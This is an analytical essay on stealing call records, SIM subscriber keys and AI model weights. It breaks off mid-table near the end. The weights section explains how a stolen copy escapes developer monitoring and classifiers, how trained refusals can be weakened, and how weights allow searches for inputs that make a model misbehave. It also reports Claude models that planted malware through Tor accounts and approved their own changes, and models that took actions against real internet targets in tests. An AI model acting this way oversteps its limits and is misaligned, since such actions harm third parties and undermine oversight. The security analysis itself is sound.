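In 2018 a mobile carrier that Cybereason has never named asked the company for help with an intrusion. Levi, Dahan and Serper's *Operation Soft Cell* describes how the hackers got in through a vulnerable internet-facing server, where they installed a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands. They collected passwords, took over the system that controls logins and created administrator accounts for themselves. Whenever the defenders shut them out, they returned later with new tools. Cybereason dealt with four more waves of attacks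 over six months and traced the group's activity back to at least 2012.

The hackers had reached the billing server and were extracting the data of "around 20" customers, mostly from politics and the military. Lior Div, Cybereason's chief executive, gave that number in Satter's *A Real-Life Thriller* (2019) and said the trail had led to about ten other firms. *Global espionage campaign targeting the telecommunications sector* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team, adds that the hackers ran searches inside the carriers' networks and did not take the full archives.

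The volumes don't fit that description very well. At 50 records a day and 200 bytes per record, 20 people produce about 73 megabytes a year. Cybereason (2019) announced that the hackers took hundreds of gigabytes of call records each time, and just 100 gigabytes would hold more than 1,300 years of records for 20 people. Satter mentions 100-gigabyte chunks in connection with the other firms, so the hackers may have been selective at one carrier and taken much more elsewhere. They may also have copied records in bulk and searched them on their own computers. Soft Cell is therefore good evidence that the hackers wanted particular people, but weaker evidence that they took only those people's records.

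Cybereason blamed a group affiliated with China, probably working for the state, and China denied involvement. The tools pointed to a group called APT10, but many of them were publicly available, and Div said the clues were so obvious that he sometimes wondered whether someone had planted them.

A thief who takes only a few people's records has less data to move, but the selection can show investigators who the targets are. Cybereason learned what the hackers wanted by looking at the files they had packed up to steal. Taking everyone's records hides which people the thief cares about.

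### The AT&T theft

The thieves who took AT&T's records in April 2024 used stolen logins to get into customer accounts at Snowflake, a cloud storage company, and didn't need to enter AT&T's telephone network. The accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, so a password was enough. AT&T learned on April 19 that a hacker was claiming to have the data, and the copying continued until April 25, according to the company's regulatory filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity (2024).

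The files covered nearly all of AT&T's mobile customers from May through October 2022, plus a very small number for one day in January 2023. The Associated Press reported in *Data of nearly all AT&T customers downloaded from a third-party platform* (2024) that AT&T counted about 109 million affected accounts. Teiss' *Hackers charged in AT&T data breach that exposed 50 billion customer records* puts the total at roughly 50 billion records, or about 460 per account. Salt Typhoon reportedly took the records of more than a million people, about a hundredth of the number of AT&T accounts affected.

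A handful of criminals carried out the operation, which required neither a state's budget nor a stock of zero-days. Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to a conspiracy against more than 165 Snowflake customers, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. The Justice Department said he had personally made at least $495,000. Cameron Wagenius, a US Army soldier who worked with three alleged co-conspirators, received 70 months in prison that September, according to Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026).

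The stolen records were less detailed than the five lines above. They gave how many times two phones were in contact and their total call time for a day or month. AT&T (2024) said the records had no time stamps, though Krebs on Security lists time stamps among the stolen data. If AT&T is right, a monthly summary of the woman's calls would show three calls with B totaling 65 minutes and two with C totaling 7 minutes, but not her daily routine. Some records included cell sites, which might narrow down where she lives without showing where she spends the night.

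The Justice Department twice decided that AT&T should delay disclosing the breach, which the disclosure rule allows only when publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks cybercriminals, told CyberScoop that Wagenius had leaked call records of President Trump and his family in a failed attempt to extort AT&T. By taking everyone's records, criminals who wanted a ransom had also obtained some that a foreign intelligence service would go to great trouble to get. There is no public evidence that a state obtained the AT&T files, but one could have used the same stolen passwords or tried to buy the data.

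### What fades, and what shorter retention would remove

AT&T's records were between about 17 and 24 months old when the thieves copied them, too old to track anyone's current movements. People move, change jobs and get new numbers, but their habits last longer than one might expect. *Tracking Human Mobility Using WiFi Signals* found that people still often visited the same places six months after the first weeks of the study. The information became outdated fastest for people who had significantly changed their routines.

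Records of contacts keep their value much longer. A call in 2022 between an official and a journalist is still evidence in 2026 that they knew each other, and calls suggesting that someone has multiple sclerosis stay revealing because the disease is lifelong. Some records become more valuable with age. A junior staffer whom no foreign intelligence service would have followed in 2022 may be a minister ten years later, and a service that kept a complete copy of the records can look up her old friends, doctors and lovers.

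Deleting records sooner protects much better against a one-time theft than against an intruder who stays, as the Soft Cell hackers did inside carriers' systems for at least two years. If AT&T had deleted everything older than a year from its Snowflake account, the thieves could not have stolen the 2022 files, although they might have found newer ones. If a carrier cuts retention from 18 months to one, a thief who copies everything in a single day gets 94% less history, but an intruder who keeps copying for two years gets only 40% less (25 months of records instead of 42).

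Moderate cuts wouldn't protect people's secrets very well either, because the Stanford team drew its medical inferences from roughly six months of logs or less. Keeping records for a much shorter time would make it harder to settle disputes over old bills and investigate crimes that come to light late. A carrier may do better to delete some fields before others. It can settle most billing disputes without knowing which tower a customer was using, so it could delete tower data after a few weeks and keep the rest. That would remove the woman's home and workplace from her older records, but B and C would remain.

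## Subscriber keys: how one file opens many conversations

To learn what people said, and not just whom they called, a foreign intelligence service can hijack a carrier's wiretap system, or record the radio signals between phones and cell towers and decrypt them. Subscriber keys make the decryption easy. Each key is usually only 16 bytes long, and SIM makers send carriers files that can hold hundreds of thousands of them.

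### Authentication between phone and network

A subscriber's SIM card and carrier share a subscriber key, K, which is usually 128 bits long. The standard that defines the authentication procedure for 3G also allows 256 bits (3GPP, 2022). Later generations have added features to this procedure but kept the same core.

1. Her carrier picks a random 128-bit number called RAND, the challenge. It uses K to compute the answer it expects from her phone, along with two temporary keys for the session. It gives these values, but not K, to the network serving her phone, which may belong to a foreign carrier if she is abroad.
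2. The serving network sends her phone RAND and a token. The token contains a counter and a check code that nobody can compute without K. Her SIM card verifies the code, which shows that the challenge came from her carrier, and then checks the counter, so an attacker can't replay an old challenge.
3. Her SIM card computes three values:
   - RES = f2(K, RAND)
   - CK = f3(K, RAND)
   - IK = f4(K, RAND)
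4. Her phone sends back RES. The network compares it with the expected answer and admits the phone if they match.

RES is the response. CK is the cipher key, which encrypts her calls and data over the air, and IK is the integrity key, which lets each side detect altered messages. The functions f2, f3 and f4 mix K with the challenge in a way that should prevent anyone from working out K from the results. CK and IK never cross the radio link, because her SIM card computes its own copies.

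An eavesdropper can pick up RAND and RES, and needs only one calculation if they also have K. Without K, they would have to search the 2^128 possible values of a 128-bit key, and a computer that tested a trillion a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

### What a thief can do with K

If a foreign service recorded the woman's calls last March and steals K today, it can take RAND from the recording and compute f3(K, RAND) to get the same CK that her phone used in March. It can do the same with any of her calls it records later. In *Forward Secrecy Extension to the Improved Extensible Authentication Protocol Method for Authentication*, Arkko, Norrman and Preuß Mattsson (2025) call the effects of a stolen key "devastating" for 5G networks that use the standard methods.

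Besides K, the service must have recorded the challenge, RAND. The network sends RAND before encryption starts, so anyone in range can copy it. 3GPP doesn't require a new authentication for every call, so one challenge may be enough to decrypt several calls, but a recording that starts just after a challenge may be unreadable up to the next one.

The service also needs the carrier's versions of the functions. Each carrier can choose its own, or it can use a ready-made set called MILENAGE. 3GPP's *Specification of the MILENAGE algorithm set* (2025) includes a 128-bit operator constant, OP, which each carrier picks for itself. The constant enters the calculations through a value that differs from card to card:

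OPc = OP ⊕ E(K, OP)

Here E(K, OP) is OP encrypted with the subscriber key, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. A thief with K and OP can compute OPc for any card, and one who already has K and OPc doesn't need OP. K alone is not enough, because OP is as hard to guess as K.

How much this helps the carrier probably depends on where the thief got K. The carrier needs OP or the OPc values to run its side of the procedure, so an intruder in the subscriber database may find them there too. 3GPP describes a secret OP as only "one more hurdle" and designed MILENAGE to be secure even if OP is public, as long as K is secret.

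Radio recordings are the hardest part to get in bulk because someone has to put an antenna within range of the target's phone. The Intercept (2015) reported that intelligence agencies install powerful antennas on top of embassies, and noted that the US embassy in Berlin is very close to the German parliament. This method works well against ministers and diplomats in a capital, but badly against a suspected agent in a small town. An intruder in the carrier's tapping function could copy that agent's calls from another continent.

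K also gives no access to call records or to conversations that nobody recorded. It removes only the encryption between the phone and the network, so messages in an end-to-end encrypted app stay unreadable.

Listening this way leaves nothing for the carrier to find. An audit of the intercept system might reveal an unauthorized tap, but an antenna that only receives has no effect on the network.

A thief can also impersonate the subscriber by programming a blank SIM card with the stolen K, the OPc value and the subscriber's identity number. The clone can answer the carrier's challenges and might receive the subscriber's calls and text messages. This is riskier than listening, because the carrier may notice the subscriber on an unfamiliar phone.

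Impersonating the network takes more work. The thief needs a false cell tower near the woman and a token whose counter her SIM card will accept. The carrier hides the counter by combining it with a value computed from K and RAND, so ordinary eavesdroppers can't read it. A thief with K can compute that value, read the counter from a recorded token and choose a higher one for the new token. But the tower has to transmit, so investigators can detect it.

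### Why old recordings stay readable

A system has forward secrecy if stealing a long-lived key does not let the thief decrypt conversations recorded earlier. Ordinary mobile authentication lacks it because K is the only subscriber secret that goes into CK. RAND changes each time but isn't secret, and K normally stays the same for the life of the SIM card. A thief who gets K after three years can rebuild CK for any session in those years if someone recorded its RAND.

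This makes it worthwhile for an intelligence service to record encrypted conversations before it can decrypt them. Christopher Soghoian, then a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, told The Intercept that key theft is like a time machine because it lets an agency listen to what people said before they became targets.

The standard by Arkko and colleagues, also known as RFC 9678, fixes this by adding a second secret that both sides later delete. They create it with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listens. Here is a version with tiny numbers, in which everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23:

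- The phone picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17.
- The network picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder when 5^3 is divided by 23, which is 10.
- The phone computes the remainder of 10^7, and the network computes the remainder of 17^3. Both get 14.

An eavesdropper who saw 17 and 10 could find the secret numbers here by trial and error. The real protocol uses elliptic curves and numbers far too large for that. If S is the shared secret, the session keys then come from a formula that looks roughly like this:

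Session keys = PRF(IK′, CK′, S)

PRF is a function whose output looks random, and IK′ and CK′ are versions of IK and CK tied to the name of the network. A thief with K can still compute IK′ and CK′ from a recording, but can't compute S, because the phone and the network have deleted the secret numbers that produced it.

The new method also protects later sessions from a thief who only listens. Carriers can use it without issuing new SIM cards because the phone does the extra calculations. An attacker with K can still get between the phone and the network and run a separate exchange with each. But the attacker has to be in the right place every time the phone authenticates, and doing that to thousands of people is expensive and risky.

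A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could recover S from a recorded exchange, and someone who also had K could then read the recording. A more immediate weakness is that the extension is optional. If the phone or the network doesn't support it, the two can fall back to the old procedure unless the carrier's policy forbids that. The extension also applies to only one family of authentication methods, so a network that uses the alternative, 5G-AKA, gets no benefit from it.

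Mobile networks have been slow to get this protection. Arkko and colleagues note that the messaging app Signal and WPA3, the current Wi-Fi security standard, already require forward secrecy. Arkko and Norrman published the underlying idea with two other researchers in August 2015, nearly ten years before it became an internet standard.

### The theft attributed to GCHQ and the NSA

Six months before that paper, The Intercept published the best-known account of a theft of subscriber keys. It relied on secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which described operations by the NSA and GCHQ in 2010 and 2011. The agencies' most prominent target was Gemalto, a Dutch-registered company and the world's largest maker of SIM cards. It produced about 2 billion cards a year and supplied some 450 carriers.

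The files of keys that SIM makers send to carriers can cover many cards. In 2011 Gemalto sent Deutsche Telekom 450,000 cards from Mexico in a single shipment. The keys alone for those cards would take up about 7 megabytes.

GCHQ tried to intercept such files on their way to the carriers. It used an NSA search system called XKEYSCORE to read the emails of people at SIM makers, carriers and equipment companies. It scored more than 150 email addresses by how often their users mentioned certain technical terms, then concentrated on those with the highest scores. Many SIM makers sent key files by email or ordinary file transfer with weak encryption, and some used none, so GCHQ often needed only to find the right message.

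The number of keys GCHQ collected in its trials varied widely. In one two-week period, the agency read the emails of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys, about 60 per person. In another, it obtained 85,000 keys from six addresses, about 14,000 each. A few people were sending very large files of keys, and finding them mattered far more than reading many mailboxes.

GCHQ also collected keys it had no immediate use for. By June 2010 it had gathered 300,000 for Somali phones, even though Somali carriers weren't on its list of interest. It shared these keys with the NSA. These counts add up to just under 400,000 keys. The Intercept wrote that the agencies harvested millions during the three months the documents cover, but the specific figures it quoted don't reach that total.

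The documents also described intrusions into company networks. According to one slide, GCHQ had planted malware on several Gemalto computers and believed it had the company's "entire network". A 2011 operation called HIGHLAND FLING aimed to get into the company's French headquarters and, through employees in Poland, into the centers where Gemalto wrote keys onto cards. GCHQ also claimed to have entered the authentication servers of unnamed carriers.

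Neither agency would comment on the operation, though GCHQ said its work was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The agencies had argued that they needed to break encryption to track terrorists and other criminals.

Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the story appeared. It accepted that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened", and linked it to two sophisticated attacks it had detected in 2010. In June, someone had tried to spy on the office network at a French site. In July, someone had sent a carrier fake emails from Gemalto addresses, with an attachment that could install malware. But the company said the intruders had reached only its office networks, where it didn't store keys, and couldn't have stolen keys on a massive scale.

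Gemalto had an obvious commercial reason to say so, and it spent less than a week investigating events from about five years earlier. Finding no sign of a deeper intrusion is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Gemalto's points about the documents are stronger. It had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve carriers listed, including the Somali carrier whose 300,000 keys GCHQ had collected. It also noted that SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in one of the agencies' tables, or about 2%.

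The documents are therefore good evidence that GCHQ collected keys in bulk from emails and file transfers, but much weaker evidence that it copied Gemalto's own key store. The slide's author may have been boasting only about access to an office network.

Gemalto also argued that stolen keys would have been of limited use because most SIM cards in the targeted countries were prepaid 2G cards that lasted only three to six months. A thief would have had to keep stealing new keys to listen to future calls, but a stolen key can still decrypt calls that were recorded earlier, after the subscriber has thrown the card away.

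The company's claim that the attack couldn't affect 3G and 4G cards was much weaker. Gemalto reasoned that someone with stolen keys couldn't connect to those networks and so couldn't spy on them. But an eavesdropper doesn't need to connect, and Arkko and colleagues, who work for the network equipment maker Ericsson, list decrypting recorded traffic as the first consequence of a stolen key, even in 5G. The claim might hold for a thief who had K but lacked the operator constant or didn't know a carrier's custom functions, but the company didn't limit it to those cases.

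In both accounts, encrypting the files properly made a difference. GCHQ's automated system failed against Pakistani carriers, which were priority targets, and its analysts suspected that the carriers had started using more secure transfers. Gemalto confirmed that its own transfers to Pakistan were secure at the time. So a fairly cheap precaution defeated this method, even when a very capable state was using it. The carriers still weren't safe, because GCHQ already had a store of keys from two of them.

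### What a new SIM card fixes

Replacing stolen subscriber keys can be expensive. In April 2025, a breach at SK Telecom, South Korea's largest carrier, exposed the data of about 23.2 million users, including subscriber keys, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion KRW*. The carrier offered every customer a free new SIM card. The Asia Business Daily's *SKT* reported a one-time cost, including compensation to shops, of about 250 billion won (roughly $180 million), or about $8 per affected user.

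A new SIM card comes with a new K. Once the carrier has registered the new key and retired the old one, a thief can't use the old key to clone the card or decrypt later calls. But each customer remains exposed until their card is replaced. SK Telecom began replacing cards on April 28 and had reached 9 million customers by June 19. At that average rate, reaching all 23.2 million would take about four and a half months.

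SK Telecom therefore also used quicker measures. It linked each SIM card to its owner's phone so that a clone wouldn't work in another device. It also developed a "SIM Reset" that changes a card's authentication information through software. The reset protects against eavesdropping only if it changes K itself. Changing only the identity number could make a clone useless but would leave the radio traffic exposed.

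None of these measures affects existing recordings. The old K and RAND will always produce the old CK, and the carrier cannot delete a foreign service's copy of the traffic.

| Measure | Calls recorded before the measure | Listening afterwards | Cloned SIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SIM card with a new K | Still readable | Blocked | Blocked |
| Linking the SIM card to one phone | Still readable | Still possible | Blocked |
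| RFC 9678, same SIM card | Still readable | Blocked, unless the attacker gets between phone and network | Still possible |

A new card almost completely solves the problem for most customers, because no foreign service was recording their phones. It does much less for a minister who works within range of an embassy antenna. If a foreign service had been recording her phone for a year before the theft, and she gets a new card two months later, the service can read up to 14 months of her calls.

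## Model weights: what a thief gets and how well they are guarded

Anyone who steals model weights and can run them has a working copy of the model and decides what to do with it, whereas a stolen subscriber key is useful only to someone who has radio traffic to decrypt or a SIM card to clone.

### What is in the file

A model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through a long series of layers. Most of the work in each layer consists of multiplying those numbers by weights and adding up the results. With two inputs, one such sum looks like this:

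output = (w₁ × input₁) + (w₂ × input₂)

If w₁ is 0.5, w₂ is −1.2 and the inputs are 2 and 1, the output is −0.2. A frontier model has a vast number of weights, and its last layer produces a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. Training begins with random weights and changes them slightly, over and over, first until the model predicts text well and then until it answers the way the developer wants.

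A thief can't skim the file for secrets the way they could skim a target list, because no single weight means much. The file also doesn't contain the developer's training data, its code or its customers' conversations. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, describes its weights as "multi-terabyte" in its *Risk Report* (February 2026). A trillion weights of two bytes each would take up 2 terabytes, a million times the size of the 10,000-entry target list described earlier.

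AI companies spend billions of dollars developing their models, as the Israeli news site ynet (2026) notes. That money pays for computing, data, staff and many failed experiments, and a thief avoids all these expenses. But a thief can't learn from the weights how to make the next model, and models become outdated quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by August it had Mythos 5 and a stronger model for internal use. A state that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had Anthropic's best model for a few months at most.

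### What the thief also needs

To run a stolen model, a thief has to fit its weights in the memory of specialized chips. A 2-terabyte model would fill 25 chips that hold 80 gigabytes each, and the text it is working on would need more memory. Most states could get 25 chips, but running thousands of hacking agents day and night would take far more. American export controls make the best chips scarcer in China, so a Chinese agency would have to take chips from other work.

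A thief also needs software that applies the weights to the text in the right order. The names and sizes of the tables in the file reveal much of the model's design, but probably not every detail, so stealing some of the developer's code would help. Engineers then have to make the system run reliably and fast.

China's AI companies already build and serve large models, so a Chinese agency could borrow everything it needs from them and use stolen weights quickly. A criminal gang or a small state would find this harder and might do better to sell the weights.

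### Using the model without the developer

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and this learned behavior is stored in the weights. The other safeguards are outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, and the developer's staff monitor customers and ban accounts. These outside safeguards don't apply to a thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights.

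Anthropic (2026) says that Fable 5, which it sells to the public, and Mythos 5, which it offers only to invited organizations, are two configurations of one model. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), explains that the weights are identical and that Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. So a thief who took the weights from computers serving ordinary Fable customers would also have Mythos. The invitation list limits who can use Mythos through Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce the number of computers that hold the weights.

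An intelligence service would gain a lot by escaping the AI developer's monitoring. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that state services were among the operators behind the AI-driven cyberattacks it had investigated. When such a service uses Claude through an account, Anthropic may see whom it is attacking and cut off its access. A service running its own copy of the weights reveals neither its targets nor its methods to Anthropic.

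Anthropic can also end unauthorized use of a model that runs on its own systems, but it could not do this for a stolen copy. In April 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use Mythos Preview, which was accessible for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

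The refusals trained into the weights are a smaller obstacle, because further training can weaken them. Anthropic itself does this to make versions of Claude that refuse fewer requests from national security users. A foreign intelligence service could go further and train the stolen model on its own hacking tools or its files on targets, which it would never send to an American company.

A state can also study the weights to find ways of attacking people who use the same model. With the weights, software can calculate how a small change in the input affects the model's output, and use this to search for text that makes the model misbehave. The state can try millions of versions in private, then use the successful ones on the real service. In February, Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies to make substantial use of its Opus 4.6 model, and it had built versions of another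 model, Sonnet 4.5, for classified networks. A state that knew how to make either model ignore its instructions might be able to turn it against those users. The state would still have to get the text into the model's input, which is difficult on a classified network, and retraining may have removed the flaw.

### Why a state would want Mythos

The most obvious reason to steal model weights is to use them for hacking. Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. An intelligence service with two zero-days and a stolen copy of Mythos might soon have the 50 that RAND thought could defeat layered defenses.

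Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's test scores. Fortune (2026) reported that the company kept the model from general release because it feared attacks on banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems. Selected organizations got access first so they could fix critical software. Once they fix a flaw, a thief can't use it against organizations that install the patch, but some American carriers had failed to install patches before Salt Typhoon.

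In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran several models under conditions similar to those a thief would have, with the usual safeguards switched off and access to the internet. According to the same blogger, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs a model took action against real targets on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

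Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models without cyber safeguards got into real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. In the most serious incident, the model tried to plant malware in a public software project. It registered accounts through the anonymity network Tor, hid the malware inside a real bug fix and used a second account to approve its own change. The model had picked the wrong target, but state hackers using such a model would choose the targets themselves.

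Some researchers doubt that Mythos adds much to what hackers can already do. Fortune cites work by the security company AISLE suggesting that smaller, openly available models could handle several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. This is a reason not to treat Mythos as the only dangerous model, but it doesn't show that the smaller ones are as good, because recognizing a flaw someone has already found is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

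In its statement on openly released models, Anthropic argued that the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to China's army for drones and its Ministry of State Security for surveillance. A stolen model could serve these purposes as well as hacking. But a ministry that wants to translate intercepted calls or search stolen call records can probably do so with a model it already has, so theft makes more sense for abilities it can't get elsewhere.

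In December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. The weights would not contain those discoveries unless the developer had later trained the model on them. But a state that stole the right model and had enough computing power might be able to repeat the work, and could then decrypt traffic it had recorded years earlier. US authorities said the threat was not immediate or widespread, according to ynet.

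Some models aren't available to outside customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported on one, Model 2, that Anthropic uses heavily for coding, agent work and data generation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. He also wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad". A state that wanted to speed up its own AI research might value Model 2 more than any model on sale.

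### RAND's routes and levels

Much of the current vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report, which lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights. They include running unauthorized code, using stolen passwords, getting into the building, tampering with equipment before it arrives and recruiting staff. A few apply only to AI, such as working out the weights from a model's answers.

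A thief needs only one open route, so a developer has to block them all. If a developer blocked each of the 38 routes with 98% reliability, and the failures were independent, all 38 defenses would hold only 46% of the time.

RAND's five security levels match the five categories of attacker in the table near the start. A developer at SL3 should therefore be able to stop crime syndicates and insiders, but only SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. RAND's proposals for SL5 included completely isolated networks and special hardware that lets a model answer questions without releasing its weights. In 2024, RAND thought no developer could yet reach SL5, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

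These levels are expert judgments because nobody can run a $1 billion attack as a test, but smaller tests are possible. In September 2026, three people from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Claude to break into OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). They did it as part of a bug-hunting program (Rao, *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, 2026). Getting into a company's systems isn't the same as getting to its weights, which should have further defenses. But the case suggests that RAND's categories are becoming dated, because they describe attackers partly by how many people they have, and three people with a strong model may now be able to do what once took a much larger team.

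### The reviews reported in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources for the ratings were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). Reuters could not independently verify the story. The reviews also warned of potentially catastrophic misuse, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026).

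Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House National Security Council and has examined the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3. She considered that level well below what it takes to resist a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

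Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't see how well a company enforces its rules or how quickly it investigates an alarm, and the difference between SL3 and slightly less than SL3 may depend on these things. But a lack of access can make a rating too high or too low, because it hides weaknesses as well as strengths. The objection also has little bearing on state hackers, because Anthropic has itself published that its protections don't cover them.

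Better security would also slow the companies down. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports Rosen's view that they need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict employees' access, all of which could delay new models. A company that did this alone would risk falling behind its rivals. That is a good argument for Neuberger's proposal, since a requirement would slow all of them. Rosen also wanted the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise.

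### What Anthropic says it guards against

Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. ASL-3 covers fewer attackers than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

| Attacker | RAND's SL3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Crime groups and corporate spies | Covered | Covered, except for about ten groups with state-level resources |
| Employees who can't get access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
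| Employees who have such access or can request it | Covered | Not covered |
| States that specifically target the developer | Not covered (SL4 and SL5) | Not covered |

The third row supports Rosen's description. In its February report, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as employees who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The term therefore covers employees with no training as spies. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders too, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of that level. Anthropic's controls may still stop some of these people. The controls include two-person approval for access to weights, limits on how fast data can leave sensitive networks, and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices.

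Anthropic wrote in February that defending against sophisticated insiders, and against states with new chains of zero-days, would take more investment in security than it had made so far. In August it kept both threats out of scope and added that no frontier developer met that standard. It listed ten controls, but in the public version it concealed caveats on six of them and didn't identify which six.

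The company's claims about ordinary attackers are also disputed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that espionage teams at Amazon and Google, whose data centers Anthropic uses, could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their businesses. If so, Anthropic's security would not stop corporate spies, although the company says it protects against them.

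Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes the company's security plans. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the physical security those environments would need. It also aims to finish most of a long list of other security improvements by July 1, 2027.

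That date may be too late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then. But if the security work takes until July, a model with those abilities could be protected for several months only by measures that don't cover state hackers.

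### No confirmed theft by a state

No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier developer's weights. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said in October 2026 that he was 90% sure there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). Even if he is right, the spies may not have taken any weights. Reports of Chinese companies "stealing" American models usually refer to distillation, which, as LawAI points out, doesn't involve downloading weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that American agencies warned about distillation in September.

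The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because most of the top-tier state attacks known to RAND's experts had stayed secret. A developer might also fail to notice a theft or choose not to announce it. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would classify the theft of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

Outsiders have obtained model weights through two well-known leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024, an employee of a company with early access to a model from the French developer Mistral posted a compressed version online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and said the model was an old one.

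Neither leak reveals much about what states can do. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into either developer's network. The leakers also wanted to share the files, whereas a state would want to keep its theft secret. The LLaMA leak is better evidence of what happens after weights get out. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops and retraining them. A frontier model in 2026 is far too large for a laptop, but states have far more computing power than hobbyists.

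### Does closing other routes encourage theft?

Anthropic's August report gave three reasons weights are getting harder to protect. The company keeps adding computers from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defenses, which helps attackers. The third reason is that Anthropic is making its models' abilities harder to get at by other means, which makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. It checks customers more strictly, limits use that leaves no data behind, and hides reasoning that would help someone distill the model.

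Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion to a state, which can also distill it into an imitation worth $400 million. Stealing the weights would add the other $600 million. If an attempt costs $100 million, it is worth making when the chance of success is above about 17%. Suppose better defenses against distillation then cut the imitation's value to $150 million. Theft would add $850 million, and an attempt would be worth making when the chance of success is above about 12%.

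So Anthropic is right that the incentive to steal rises, but in this example it would change the decision only for states with a 12% to 17% chance of success. A state as capable as China probably expects better odds than that against a developer at SL3, so it would have had reason to try anyway. The argument also adds little for Model 2, because outsiders never had another way to access it.

Anthropic can't close every route, because other companies publish models that anyone can download. The blogger who summarized the August report thinks one of them, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5. If that is right, a state has much less reason to steal Mythos, however strict Anthropic is with its customers. It would still have a reason to steal a clearly better model.

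Anthropic still has reason to close the other routes. Far more groups can misuse an account or distill a model than can steal weights from a guarded network, so closing those routes probably reduces the number who end up with the model's abilities. But a developer that closes them should also make theft harder. In the example above, the cost of an attempt would have to rise from $100 million to about $142 million to bring the threshold back to one in six.

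## How much one point of access yields, and how fast it can be taken

Stealing weights takes more effort if the thief has to stay in the network for weeks, and the length of the stay depends partly on how much data the thief has to copy out. The four assets differ greatly in size. One break-in can yield a lot of value, whether in a file smaller than a photo or in an archive that takes weeks to copy.

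### Four assets at the same speed

Suppose a thief can send data out at 100 megabits a second, about the speed of a home broadband connection. That is 12.5 megabytes a second, and the time needed is the size divided by the rate. All the inputs are illustrations and don't describe any real company:

- The target list has 10,000 phone numbers at 15 bytes each, without the details of the orders.
- The key file covers 27 million subscribers, a few million more than the SK Telecom breach exposed. Each takes 32 bytes, half for the key and half for the OPc value.
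- The model has a trillion weights at one byte each. Two bytes each would double the time.
- The call records cover 100 million people for six months, with 10 records a day at 100 bytes each.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
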